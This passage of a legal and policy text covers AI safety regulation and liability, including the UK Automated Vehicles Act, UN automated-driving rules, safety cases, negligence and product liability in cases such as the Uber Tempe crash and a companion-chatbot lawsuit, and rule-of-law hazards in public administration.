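The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the clearest attempt so far to put a continuing safety duty for an AI system on a named company. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" of good repute and financial standing. This company is to have general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, meaning it can travel "safely and legally" with nobody monitoring it. On journeys with no human in charge, a licensed operator is to be responsible for detecting and responding to problems.

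The Secretary of State for Transport judges the vehicle by the locations and circumstances in which it will drive. The same car could therefore pass the assessment for driving in a quiet suburb but fail it for central London. If a vehicle can signal a person to take over, the rules must aim to give that person enough time to do so and to ensure that the vehicle operates safely if nobody responds.

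The government can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected breach. It can also issue a compliance notice, setting out what the company must do and by when, or a redress notice, requiring it to put right or compensate for the harm. According to Mason's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), the sanctions also include fines. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding required information, is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A senior manager who consents to the original offence also commits it.

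Most of this is not yet in force. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full Act to take effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that the part on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, except for its civil sanctions. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft for consultation only in June 2026.

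The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, such as responding to hazards in advance and driving predictably. The minimum standard is that of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of an average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The government decided against a numerical target, partly because early deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met it.

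A rough calculation supports that decision. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. To be 95% confident that its fleet's rate is lower, a company would need about 600 million miles without a single death. The consultation cites a study by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, that covered 56.7 million driverless miles and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is encouraging evidence about serious injuries, which are more common than deaths, but the distance is less than a tenth of that needed to show a lower death rate. Before authorisation, a company will therefore need a safety case that combines evidence from simulation, track tests and road trials in one argument.

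### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists an audited safety management system, credible test methods, data recording and continuous monitoring among the manufacturer's duties. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. The forum produced two texts, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries including the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether to adopt it.

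A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules still contain some firm limits. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a vehicle can't rely on a system that modifies itself by learning in real time. A prescriptive rule is sensible here, because once the system modified itself, the safety case would describe software that no longer existed.

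The United Nations' (2026) official notice of the regulation, dated 30 July 2026, gives member countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth do so, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month. In the United States, the road safety regulator is preparing only voluntary guidance and will take comments on it until July 2027.

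| Regime | Who holds the duty | What they must show | To whom | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore platforms | Operator or owner | Control of major accident hazards | HSE and Secretary of State | Prosecution; no right to operate |
| EU railways | Train company and track manager | An adequate safety management system | Safety authority | Restriction, suspension or loss of certificate |
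| English health software | Maker and hospital | Control of risks to patients | Maker to hospital; hospital keeps its own record | Mainly loss of contracts |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Self-driving entity and licensed operator | Continuing safe and legal driving; competent supervision of journeys | Secretary of State | Notices, fines, suspension, prosecution |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | Safety management system, safety case and monitoring | National approval authority | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |

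### A safety case for a wildfire detector

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues set out how a safety case for AI could fit together. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the argument has up to four parts:

1. **Ethics.** The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. No group should bear only the risks, for example.
2. **System.** The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both within its intended conditions and outside them.
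3. **Purpose-specific model.** A model trained for a particular task meets the requirements that follow from the system's hazards.
4. **General-purpose model.** If the system uses such a model, its developer has tested and limited its dangerous capabilities.

One of the paper's examples is a satellite with a neural network that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. The two hazards are that the services miss a fire or send crews to a fire that doesn't exist. The claims and requirements in the table below follow the paper, except that the last row simplifies its approach to confidence. The evidence is a suggestion.

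| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The services learn of fires in time | Warnings arrive within three hours of a fire starting and give its position to within 200 metres | Orbit and cloud records; timed drills |
| The system recognises fires | It identifies 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures | Tests on new images from the same region and season |
| False alarms don't tie up crews | There are no more than with the existing service, about 52 a month | A comparison over the same months |
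| The analysts found the important hazards | People with different expertise searched for them and reviewed the list | Review records; reports of incidents |

The 95% requirement covers only fires that the satellite captures. Suppose 100 fires start in a month, and the satellite passes over 60 of them soon enough for a warning within three hours. A model that finds 95% of those 60 would give 57 warnings in time, and a perfect model would give 60. An authority that saw only the model's test results might expect five late or missing warnings, but there would be 43. A second satellite or a few watchtowers would help far more than a better model. An assessor would discover this from the first row of the table.

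Habli, Hawkins and colleagues also attach a separate *confidence argument* to each point where a reader might doubt the main argument, explaining why the evidence is good enough. They expect the whole safety case to change as the operator learns how the system performs in use. For the wildfire detector, that would mean comparing warnings with fire service records every season.

### Confirmation bias

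An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson raises this objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), which had circulated since 2011. The regulator may share the bias, because it starts from the company's argument instead of looking for its own reasons to think the system unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that writing a safety case without such bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

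Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied to Leveson's point in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). In American aviation, engineers who often work for the manufacturer can approve designs on the regulator's behalf, and Ladkin asked why they didn't suffer badly from the same bias. A message on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment in both kinds of regime, with no visible systematic bias. These replies suggest that the problem isn't peculiar to safety cases, but they don't show that it is harmless. Aviation also became a much less reassuring comparison after the 737 MAX crashes.

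Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) defend safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. The law could reduce the bias by requiring someone outside the project team to write the best case that the system is unsafe, and the company to answer it. STPA would be a good starting point for the critic's case. For the wildfire detector, the critic would probably ask which fires the satellite never sees.

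### The Nimrod and paper safety

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had a long record of service. BAE Systems, the contractor, had left more than 40% of the hazards it identified "open", or unresolved.

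MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. This is a serious objection to safety cases for AI, because companies can now generate long, plausible documents at almost no cost.

But Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, renaming them "risk cases", and making them shorter, easier to understand, and the work of the people who operate the system. The Nimrod also lacked an independent regulator, since the Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, flew it and approved its safety. An outside inspector could have counted the open hazards and refused approval without understanding fuel systems. The law should therefore require the company to list unresolved hazards at the front of the safety case, and inspectors should compare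 the document with what staff actually do.

### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and key FAA officials didn't know how powerful the software had become during development. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and about $244 million was a criminal penalty.

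The Boeing 737 MAX didn't go through a British-style safety case regime, so the accidents are not direct evidence against safety cases. But they showed that any authority that relies on a company's own staff to find problems may never hear about the most expensive ones. This problem would be worse for AI if authorities could neither reproduce a company's tests nor hire people who understood them.

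It is hard for the FAA to avoid delegating some checks to manufacturers, because it could not employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Congress restricted this delegation in 2020, and in 2024 the FAA required aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems. An AI authority could delegate routine checks to companies but do its own review of anything new whose failure could kill people. It could also protect the companies' assessors from pressure by their managers.

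Under the British offences on automated vehicles, a carmaker could be prosecuted if it told the government about an early version of its software and hid a later, more powerful one. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company gave misleading information relevant to safety, but not that the car was badly designed. The company could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

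### Legal certainty

A company can check that a guard is five millimetres thick, but it can't be sure whether an authority or a court will consider its AI system "acceptably safe". The problem is worse for AI than for older technology because engineers agree less about good practice. Ryan, Porter and colleagues point out in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that this lack of agreement makes it hard for a company to justify its work by showing that it followed accepted conventions, even though there are now more than 400 standards related to AI.

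A legislature also can't solve the problem by requiring, say, 90% confidence in the safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method for calculating such a figure would give trustworthy results in practice.

Legislators can partly address this by attaching the most severe penalties to clearly defined acts. An offshore operator knows whether the regulator has accepted its safety case, and a carmaker knows whether it has told the truth. The Automated Vehicles Act relies mostly on civil measures to enforce its vaguer standard of safe driving. If a company's vehicle drives badly, the company may get a compliance notice that lists the actions it must take and sets a deadline, so it knows specifically what is required before it has to comply.

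Prior acceptance also lets a company learn the regulator's decision before it invests in a full launch, and published guidance makes that decision more predictable. A document listed for the UN forum's November meeting would guide authorities in applying the new rules consistently (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Some uncertainty will remain, but companies in a fast-changing field may prefer it to a detailed rule that forbids a safer design.

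### Where the system ends

Anyone with a legal duty for a system's safety will want to know what the system includes. Pipelines from other platforms fed the Piper Alpha fire. Under HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, safety cases should therefore cover connected installations and pipelines that could affect the platform, including equipment beyond the 500-metre zone around it. Any well connected to the platform counts as part of it. The operator has to plan for what neighbouring operators might do, even though it doesn't control them.

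A legislature can settle many such disputes in advance by naming a responsible party for each part and a default party for the rest. The Automated Vehicles Act does this for traffic offences. The government can't issue a notice to the self-driving entity if the offence was "wholly caused" by the licensed operator's failure to follow its own rules. If poor software and a slow operator both contributed, the self-driving entity can still get a notice. This prevents both companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming each other. It may seem harsh on the self-driving entity, but that company can use its contract with the operator to share the cost.

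The boundaries of AI systems are harder to draw. One software fault could stop thousands of cars at once and block the roads for ambulances, even if every car stopped safely. According to another GlobalAutoRegs entry, from October 2026, the European Commission has proposed that the UN rules include a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. A system may also depend on suppliers whose work its operator can't inspect. *The AI Safety Paradox* calls the opacity of AI supply chains a structural barrier to safety. A safety case can't remove that barrier, but an authority can reject a safety case that depends on a supplier's component without evidence of how the component behaves. Large suppliers would then have a commercial reason to provide that evidence.

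### Whether regulators can judge the argument

Inspectors can enforce prescriptive rules by following a checklist, but assessing a safety case requires someone who can tell a good argument from a bad one. *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* says that both regulators and users need this expertise. Few authorities have many people who understand both AI and hospitals, and AI companies can pay such people more.

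The offshore regime gave the HSE a heavy workload at the start. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, companies submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs, all but one on time. The regulations had allowed a transitional period for the HSE to assess them. Even over the full 30 months before November 1995, the HSE would have had to assess about seven a month.

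If 200 hospitals each used the same 20 AI tools and wrote a safety case for each one, they would produce 4,000, nearly 19 times the offshore total. The tools' 20 makers would write only one each, but each maker's case would affect every hospital. An authority could therefore examine all the makers' cases before the tools went on sale and inspect a sample of the hospitals' cases. If it inspected 5% of the hospitals' cases a year, it would read 200, fewer than the HSE received at the start. It could choose half of these at random, so that no hospital could count on being left out, and the other half from hospitals where staff had reported problems or results had become worse.

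Fees from the companies could pay for specialists, as long as the authority's budget didn't depend on approving products. An authority that still couldn't understand an argument should be able to reject it for that reason. Hospital staff, who would have to use the same document on the ward, would probably struggle with it too.

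## Fault and liability when many actors share a system

People injured by an AI system usually have to sue someone to get compensation. Under *negligence*, they have to show that somebody was careless. Under *strict liability*, which many countries apply to defective products, they need only show that a defect caused their injury. Both rules are easiest to apply when one company made the product and one person used it. They are harder to apply when many actors are involved. For example, a patient who dies after a missed case of sepsis may have depended on a vendor, a hospital, a laboratory and the developer of the underlying model.

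### Negligence and the problem of many hands

A claimant in negligence must have suffered harm, and generally has to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the claimant's position.
2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without that lack of care.
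4. **Foreseeability.** A reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen harm of that kind.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on how English law deals with harm from AI. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) summarises the statement's conclusions. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose, such as the sepsis alert. The developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses it could not foresee. A hospital trust can't escape its duty to patients by blaming a defect in a vendor's tool.

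A patient who knows whom to sue still has to prove causation. Mozilla (2025) describes the "problem of many hands", in which several companies contribute to an opaque system and it is hard to tell which is responsible for the harm. The gradual decline of the sepsis alert shows how serious this problem can be. At launch, 360 of 500 septic patients received treatment because of an alarm. Four years later only 277 of 500 did, so the number who missed out rose from 140 to 223. Suppose that every change behind the decline was careless, and that the original 140 would have missed out anyway.

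| Change | Who made it | Extra patients who miss out | Share of the 223 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New format for results | Laboratory | 18 | 8% |
| Fewer night staff | Hospital | 23 | 10% |
| Retraining on other hospitals' patients | Vendor | 21 | 9% |
| Same doctors answer a second ward's alarms | Hospital | 21 | 9% |
| All four | | 83 | 37% |

A court normally asks whether the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. For a patient with no other evidence, the chance that it did is only 37%, even counting all four changes together. All 223 patients could therefore lose in court, although the changes harmed 83 of them.

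Good records would help some of these patients, for example a log showing that an alarm sounded while the only doctor was on the other ward. English courts can also relax the test. Whittaker notes that courts may ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage, and cites the *Fairchild* exception, created for workers exposed to asbestos by several employers. The courts have kept that exception narrow, so the patients couldn't count on it.

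### Fraser and Suzor on what people can foresee

Developers often have the further defence that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, argue that this defence looks strong partly because lawyers misunderstand what an AI hazard is. If they treat the hazard as one aberrant output, the claimant has to find its technical cause and somebody who could have foreseen it. There may be no such person, because the output depends on the training data, the model, the software connected to it and the user's own words.

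Fraser and Suzor draw on system safety to describe the hazard as a set of socio-technical conditions, including what the system lets people do, the setting in which they use it, and how the organisations involved arrange their work. People choose many of these conditions, and can often see that a combination is dangerous without knowing which output will cause the harm. At the English chemical plant, nobody had to predict a warning about gearbox oil to know that catalyst without enough cooling water was dangerous. Different participants in the supply chain can foresee different conditions and take different kinds of care. Fraser and Suzor think this makes it easier to apply negligence and other laws that use the same concepts.

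Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, gives the example of companion chatbots, used for friendship or romance. Some companies marketed them to people with poor mental health, let children use them and offered cruel or possessive characters. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people attribute a personality to even very simple conversational programs. A company that made these choices could therefore foresee that its chatbot could foster dependency and encourage self-harm, even if it couldn't foresee any particular message.

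One lawsuit concerned Sewell Seltzer III, a 14-year-old American who took his own life after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI website. Fraser notes that the site's interface imitated ordinary text messaging. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims against Character.AI and Google, including negligence, to proceed, according to LSJ's *AI chatbots and human rights*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what the companies should have foreseen.

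Applied to a companion app, the argument might divide responsibility like this:

| Participant | What it could foresee | Care it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Users in distress will trust what the model tells them | Test long emotional conversations; tell app companies about failures |
| Company that runs the app | Children and lonely people will become dependent on some characters | Check ages; remove abusive characters; change the advertising |
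| App shop | Children will download an app that anyone can get | Enforce age ratings |
| Clinic that recommends the app | Some patients will use it in a crisis | Choose patients carefully; give them a person to call |

The argument is most convincing where somebody chose a dangerous arrangement, and less helpful where a model behaves strangely in a well-run one. It also leaves causation as hard to prove as before, since a claimant who proves that the advertising was reckless must still show that better advertising would have prevented the death. And a lawyer can make almost any harm seem foreseeable by describing the conditions broadly enough. For example, "people become attached to chatbots" is true of many users who come to no harm. A court would have to insist on conditions specific enough that the company could have acted on them.

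### Foreseeability and autonomous agents

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), by a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, proposes changing the legal test instead. It deals with AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps with little human supervision. American courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether there was a duty, whether it was breached, and whether the harm was too remote from the careless act. Juries usually decide the last two questions, but the judge decides whether there was a duty and can end the case by finding that there was none.

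States differ on how a judge should do this. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that harm was foreseeable at this stage. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume it unless there are strong reasons of policy or principle against a duty. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, and this approach worries Abungu most. Suppose an AI agent that schedules a hospital's operations gives a heart patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win before a jury heard the case.

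Abungu proposes that courts recognise a duty whenever an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) injures somebody. The heart patient's family would then get their case before a jury, and the developer could still show that it had taken reasonable care. The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers.

The justification is that developers chose to use unpredictable models. They could use models that people can interpret, such as simple decision trees, but they prefer more accurate ones, so they shouldn't benefit when nobody can explain an error. Abungu adds that American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct left the claimant without evidence. In the 1970 case of *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody saw what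 happened, and the motel had to prove that the lack of a lifeguard didn't cause the deaths. The same rule would help the warehouse worker whose forklift kept no record of why it failed to detect a pedestrian.

The point about decision trees is weak for agents, because a decision tree couldn't do most of what agents do. The developer's real choice was to sell an opaque agent for tasks in which a mistake can kill. But the hospital also chose to buy the agent, so the same reasoning supports a duty on the hospital. Fraser and Suzor's approach has an advantage here, because it applies to everyone in the supply chain and a court can use it without changing the law. Fraser and Suzor would ask whether a nurse could see the agent's priorities, and whether anyone had time to check them.

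*Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties. It proposes asking who controlled the means, who relied on whose expertise, and who departed from the shared task, with the log of the interaction as the main evidence. If the log showed that the agent had asked a manager to confirm the schedule and the manager had done so without reading it, the hospital would bear more of the blame. But the log wouldn't show that the manager had 300 schedules to confirm that day.

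In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) propose letting responsibilities overlap. One party might have a duty to report a problem without a duty to solve it. For example, a hospital that noticed staff ignoring alarms would have to tell the vendor, even if only the vendor could change the alarm threshold. Custers and colleagues concede that this may not close every liability gap, may discourage innovation, and may need courts to work out the details.

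### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, was supposed to take over if the system failed. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Vasquez was looking down towards a mobile phone.

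At roughly 40 miles an hour, or 18 metres per second, the car covered about 100 metres in those 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 27 metres before braking, then needs another 23 metres to stop if the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. An attentive driver who noticed Herzberg when the system did could have stopped in half the distance. A driver might have noticed her later on a dark street, but half the warning time would still have been just enough to stop.

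In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US accident investigators concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by the phone. They also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators badly, and done too little to stop them from becoming complacent about the automation. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Fortune (2019) adds that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash.

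| Party | What the investigators found | What happened in law |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Didn't watch the road | Charged with negligent homicide; pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Poor risk assessment and supervision; too little protection against complacency | No criminal charge; a settlement with Herzberg's family |
| Arizona | Too little oversight of testing | No prosecution |

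The investigators also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk as a factor. The Arizona prosecutor concluded that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

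The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term only partly fits Vasquez, who had a working brake pedal and, on the calculation above, probably enough time to use it. But Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in that position to respond instantly.

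Fraser and Suzor's approach works well on these facts. The software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it started predicting her path afresh. Few people could have foreseen that exact sequence, but Uber could foresee that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, which its software did not allow for, and that a lone operator would become inattentive. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. According to Fortune, Uber later told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. A court should be careful with that evidence, because negligence depends on what the company knew or should have known at the time. Uber's use of only one operator is better evidence of breach, since it had previously used two.

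No court tested any of this. Criminal negligence requires a much more serious failure than a civil claim does, and the family settled its claim against Uber without a finding of fault. The system view explains the accident better than the criminal case did, but we can't tell from Tempe whether judges would adopt it.

### Liability without fault

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As Singhal explains, it treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale,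 and its effects on other products that people use with it.

The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The AI Act's high-risk duties could serve as such rules once they start to apply. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

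For the sepsis alert, a patient could argue that the vendor's retrained model was defective without proving that the vendor was careless. But the chance that the retraining made the difference was only 9%, so the patient couldn't show that a causal link was likely. The patient also couldn't use the directive against the hospital for cutting its night staff, because the hospital didn't make the product. The hospital would become liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the alert. Claims about staffing depend on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

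Foreseeability also still matters under strict liability, because in most countries a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so a family that wrongly loses a benefit can't claim for that loss under it. Whittaker notes that strict product liability in Britain probably doesn't cover pure software, though the Law Commission plans to review this.

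For physical harm, Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would go further and make manufacturers and deployers pay for every injury that arises from the use of AI, even without a defect. The hospital would then share the cost of injuries that its staffing decisions contributed to. But it is hard to decide which injuries "arise from" the use of AI. The 140 septic patients who missed out at launch might have been no better off without the alert, and the vendor and hospital might drop a tool that saves lives if they had to compensate all of them. The rule therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, which brings back some of the problem with causation.

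Other scholars prefer to keep fault as the basis for liability. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, argues that calling an activity "high-risk" isn't enough to justify strict liability, and that fault allows a court to examine what each party did. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for claims against developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. Both rules are useful in a shared system. Strict liability suits product defects, because the patient can't inspect the vendor's work, while negligence can apply to the hospital managers who cut the night shift.

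#### Liability and approval before sale

Some American proposals combine liability with approval in advance. In 2023 the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent body, and letting people harmed by AI sue. One argument for the combination is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a release has a 1% chance of causing €1 billion of damage, the expected damage is €10 million. But a start-up with assets of €5 million has an expected loss of only €50,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Approval or compulsory insurance can make up for that weak incentive.

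Legislators who combine approval with liability must decide whether approval protects a company from claims. The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's state-law claims about its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a claim about a drug's warning label, even though the same regulator had approved the label. For AI the second approach is safer, because a licence covers the system that the authority examined, and that system may have changed by the time it causes harm.

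### Blame and just culture

Leveson's lesson that blame is the enemy of safety is awkward for a legal system that has to decide who pays and whom to punish. Once investigators have someone to blame, they have less reason to ask why that person's mistake was so easy to make. People who fear punishment also hide their mistakes, so nobody else can learn from them.

Negligence law can similarly discourage companies from documenting hazards. Suppose the sepsis vendor's hazard analysis warns that staff may stop responding if there are too many false alarms. If the vendor does nothing and a patient dies, that warning is strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. A vendor that never did the analysis may still be liable for what it should have known, but the family will find this harder to prove. A legal duty to carry out the analysis would help, because failing to do it would itself be a breach.

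The usual reply to Leveson's worry is a just culture, in which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but remain answerable for recklessness. A 2014 EU regulation on safety reports in civil aviation puts this into law. It protects staff whose decisions were in line with their experience and training, but not those responsible for gross negligence or wilful violations. In the hospital, the same rule would protect a doctor who responded slowly to an alarm after weeks in which four out of five had been false, but not one who switched off the alarms to sleep.

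The law can also keep accident investigation separate from decisions about blame. In the United States, claimants can't use NTSB accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages, although they can get the underlying facts elsewhere. American law gives similar protection to reports that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not to medical records. If an AI incident register followed the same rule, a vendor could describe a near miss frankly but couldn't hide its logs.

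In a just culture, somebody has to decide which mistakes were honest, and an employer has an interest in the answer. Uber forbade operators to use their phones, so in its own inquiry it could have classed Vasquez's conduct as a violation rather than an honest mistake, without asking about the second operator. An outside body should therefore examine the organisation before anyone judges the employee. Even then, a pilot who reports a mistake may still be prosecuted, because the aviation regulation doesn't displace national criminal law.

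A just culture also does not compensate anyone. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and Morgan, 2025) distinguishes several senses of responsibility, including having caused an outcome, having a role that carries duties, being legally liable, and deserving moral blame. These can fall on different parties. A hospital can owe a patient's family compensation because of its role, even if no doctor or nurse deserves blame.

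Companies may ask for the same protection as their staff, but their case is much weaker. Their managers chose the alarm threshold and the size of the night shift, which a nurse can't do, and may have saved money by doing so. They can reasonably ask that an honest incident report not become the main evidence against them. But if they knew that patients were missing treatment and kept the figures from the regulator, protecting them would defeat the purpose of reporting.

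## Fundamental rights and the rule of law as safety concerns

When a public agency wrongly stops a family's benefit, the family may lose its home, and the state may have violated the family's rights. *Fundamental rights* are basic legal entitlements that people hold mainly against the state, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing. The *rule of law* requires officials to act within the law and not use their power arbitrarily. System safety can help protect both if a violated right counts as a loss.

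Leveson's definition of a loss is broad enough to include violations of fundamental rights, but other engineers define safety more narrowly. Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that safety assessments have traditionally covered harm to health, property and the environment. On that view, a discriminatory algorithm is unsafe only if it also causes one of these harms.

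An analyst's list of losses should include violations of fundamental rights, not just the harms that follow from them. Suppose an agency secretly combines a person's tax, housing and benefit records, finds nothing suspicious and deletes the results. The person suffers no measurable harm, but the agency may still have violated their right to privacy, which a list containing only harms would miss.

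### Arbitrary power as a hazard

In *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, Nouws and Dobbe (2024) apply system safety to public agencies. They argue that legal theorists study laws and the people who apply them, but mostly overlook how software shapes what officials do. They propose treating harm to citizens or an undesirable imbalance of power as the loss, and any opportunity for arbitrary conduct as a hazard, which exists even if every official is honest.

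They take four forms of arbitrary conduct from legal theory. The first two columns of the table follow their account, and the last two give suggestions for an agency that pays benefits.

| Form of arbitrary conduct | How software can make it possible | Constraint | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone decides by personal preference | A developer settles the meaning of a vague legal rule while writing code | A responsible lawyer approves each rule in the code | Cases in which caseworkers disagree with the software |
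| People can't take part or object | Several organisations supply parts of the system and none answers for the result | One office hears objections and can have the software changed | Number and outcome of objections |
| People can't understand or predict decisions | Neither officials nor citizens can follow how the system works | The agency uses only factors it can explain | Questions from claimants |
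| A decision is unfair in the particular case | The system selects people by comparing them with others | A caseworker examines the person's own circumstances before any penalty | Rates of checks and errors for different groups |

The analyst then maps who controls what, including the developers, because automation often moves discretion from the caseworker who meets the claimant to a designer who never meets them. The analyst checks each control for the same four kinds of error as in STPA.

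Designers should eliminate hazards where they can. For the hazards that remain, Nouws and Dobbe note that engineers often prefer passive controls to active ones, since a guard rail works in any weather but a lane-keeping system may not. A benefits agency could eliminate one hazard by not collecting nationality. As a passive control, it could build software that cannot stop a payment. It could also limit damage by continuing payments during an appeal. Nouws and Dobbe also want feedback that can send a system back to its designers, because otherwise the same error may recur after every successful appeal.

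### The SyRI judgment

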